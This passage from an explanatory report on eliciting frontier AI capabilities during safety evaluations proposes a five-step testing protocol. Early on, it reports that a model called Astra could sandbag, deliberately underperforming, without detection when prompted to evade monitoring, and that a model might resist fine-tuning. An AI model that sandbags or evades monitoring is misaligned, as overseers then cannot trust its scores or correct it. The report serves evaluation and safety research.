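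Outside testers often have less time and access than the developer. The UK AI Security Institute ran four short tests of how well people could monitor Astra's reasoning, but could not complete the tests of Astra as an agent. OpenAI gave SecureBio better access for biology testing by supplying a helpful-only version of Astra and switching off the filters.

Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on evaluations, gives developers a reason to train even a closed model for the evaluated tasks. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag without detection, based largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. The finding isn't evidence that Astra sandbagged of its own accord, but it does mean that reading a model's reasoning no longer reliably rules out sandbagging. Fine-tuning provides a separate check, although a model might resist that too.

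### What the rules require

The European Union's code of practice ties elicitation to the abilities of likely misusers. In an example safety framework based partly on the code, METR (2025) asks for state-of-the-art elicitation, open-ended testing for unexpected abilities and "appropriate safety margins".

These standards can lead to different tests of a closed model. Matching what ordinary users could do requires good prompting and many attempts, while state-of-the-art elicitation would include training. If thieves might steal the weights, both standards require training, because the thieves could train the model themselves. How much testing a closed model needs therefore depends partly on how well the developer protects the weights.

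The industry's own guidance is less specific. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from an association of AI developers, recommends proper elicitation and consistent testing protocols across models. These aims can conflict. The Python opening helped Qwen's maths models but hurt Llama, so using the same prompt for both would have given a misleading comparison. It would be fairer for evaluators to spend the same amount of effort on eliciting each model's capabilities and let the prompts differ.

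In *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, the Future of Life Institute (2026) praises Anthropic for strong elicitation in its tests of autonomous research and scheming. It also finds that the leading developers' frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits. Without a threshold, evaluators don't know which score would change the decision, so it is hard to judge how much elicitation is enough. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes this complaint about Anthropic's biology tests of its next model, Claude Mythos 5.2. He agrees the model has not crossed the higher threshold, but wants to know what result would have shown that it had.

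### When to stop

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* treats knowing when elicitation is sufficient as an open problem. Evaluators can stop once a model crosses the capability threshold, but until then there is always another prompt, tool or training run to try, and it might work even if every earlier method failed.

Evaluators can stop when further work no longer raises the score, but the score may have leveled off only because they have run out of good ideas. In Hofstätter and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning brought out some programming ability that prompting and steering had missed. A plateau is more convincing if it holds across methods that work in different ways, as it did when OpenAI tried reinforcement learning, imitation and repeated sampling on gpt-oss. Evaluators can also try their methods on a password-locked copy of the model. If they can't recover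 an ability they know is there, they have little reason to trust a low score on one they are unsure about.

Another rule is to stop after spending as much as a likely misuser could. This gives evaluators a definite stopping point, and it suits an inability case better than searching for the model's absolute limit. But evaluators have to guess the misuser's budget, and a fixed budget buys more every year. The rule also doesn't help with dangers that come from the model itself, since there is no misuser's budget to match.

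Evaluators need both rules. They can use a misuser's budget to decide how far to take elicitation, and the shape of the curve up to that point to estimate how much they might still be missing.

### A protocol

The following protocol is a synthesis. Its parts come from different groups, and none of them tested the whole sequence.

1. State the budget of the person the test is about, including money, data, skill and access to the weights. Wallace and colleagues did this for gpt-oss, and Redwood Research proposes comparing the evaluators' labour and skill with the adversary's. The evaluators should also name the score that would change the decision.

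2. Remove refusals, then report pass@k beside pass@1. Chen and colleagues provide the estimator, and OpenAI reports both figures on one of its tests of reverse engineering. The value of k should be the number of attempts the misuser could make and check.

3. Train the model on a few examples that are not in the test, and plot the score against both the number of examples and the computing power. The idea comes from Wang and colleagues' one-example training and from Taylor and colleagues' use of a single transcript. Computing power needs its own axis because one example can involve two million attempts. Evaluators should try several examples separately, since one badly chosen maths problem roughly halved a model's score in Li and colleagues' experiments. They also need a third set of tasks for choosing the best checkpoint, as Wallace and colleagues had with Cybench. If a few examples produce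 most of the gain, elicitation is the likelier explanation, in line with Donoway and colleagues' work on EDL.

4. Give the same training to a control model, preferably an older one that is already public. Frontier Model Forum recommends controls and baselines in general terms. This step would have filled the main gap in the gpt-oss study, where the other open models had no such training. A second control would train the new model with random rewards, as Shao and colleagues did, or on unhelpful text, as Greenblatt and colleagues did. Any gain from that is probably format correction or a change of habits.

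5. Add a safety margin. METR recommends one to cover improvements by the developer before the next evaluation and by outsiders, particularly if someone steals the weights.

Evaluators can use the curve from step 3 to help set the size of the margin. Suppose the threshold is 50% and a misuser could spend $1 million. The evaluators spend $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000 on training, and the model scores 28%, 33% and 38%. If the trend continues, spending $1 million would raise the score to 43%. Adding 8 points for better tools, the amount by which METR improved its GPT-4 agent, brings the estimate to 51%. The developer could not then use the test to argue that the model is below the threshold, even though the highest measured score was 12 points below it.

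Such estimates are rough. A curve can bend upwards when a model becomes reliable enough to finish long tasks, so using the full budget is safer than extrapolating to it. Doing this for every model and every danger would be expensive. The protocol is most useful when a developer relies on a low score that is close enough to the threshold for training to matter. It also produces a model deliberately trained to be dangerous. OpenAI kept the weights of its fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss private and published only an outline of the method, and other developers would need to guard such models at least as carefully.
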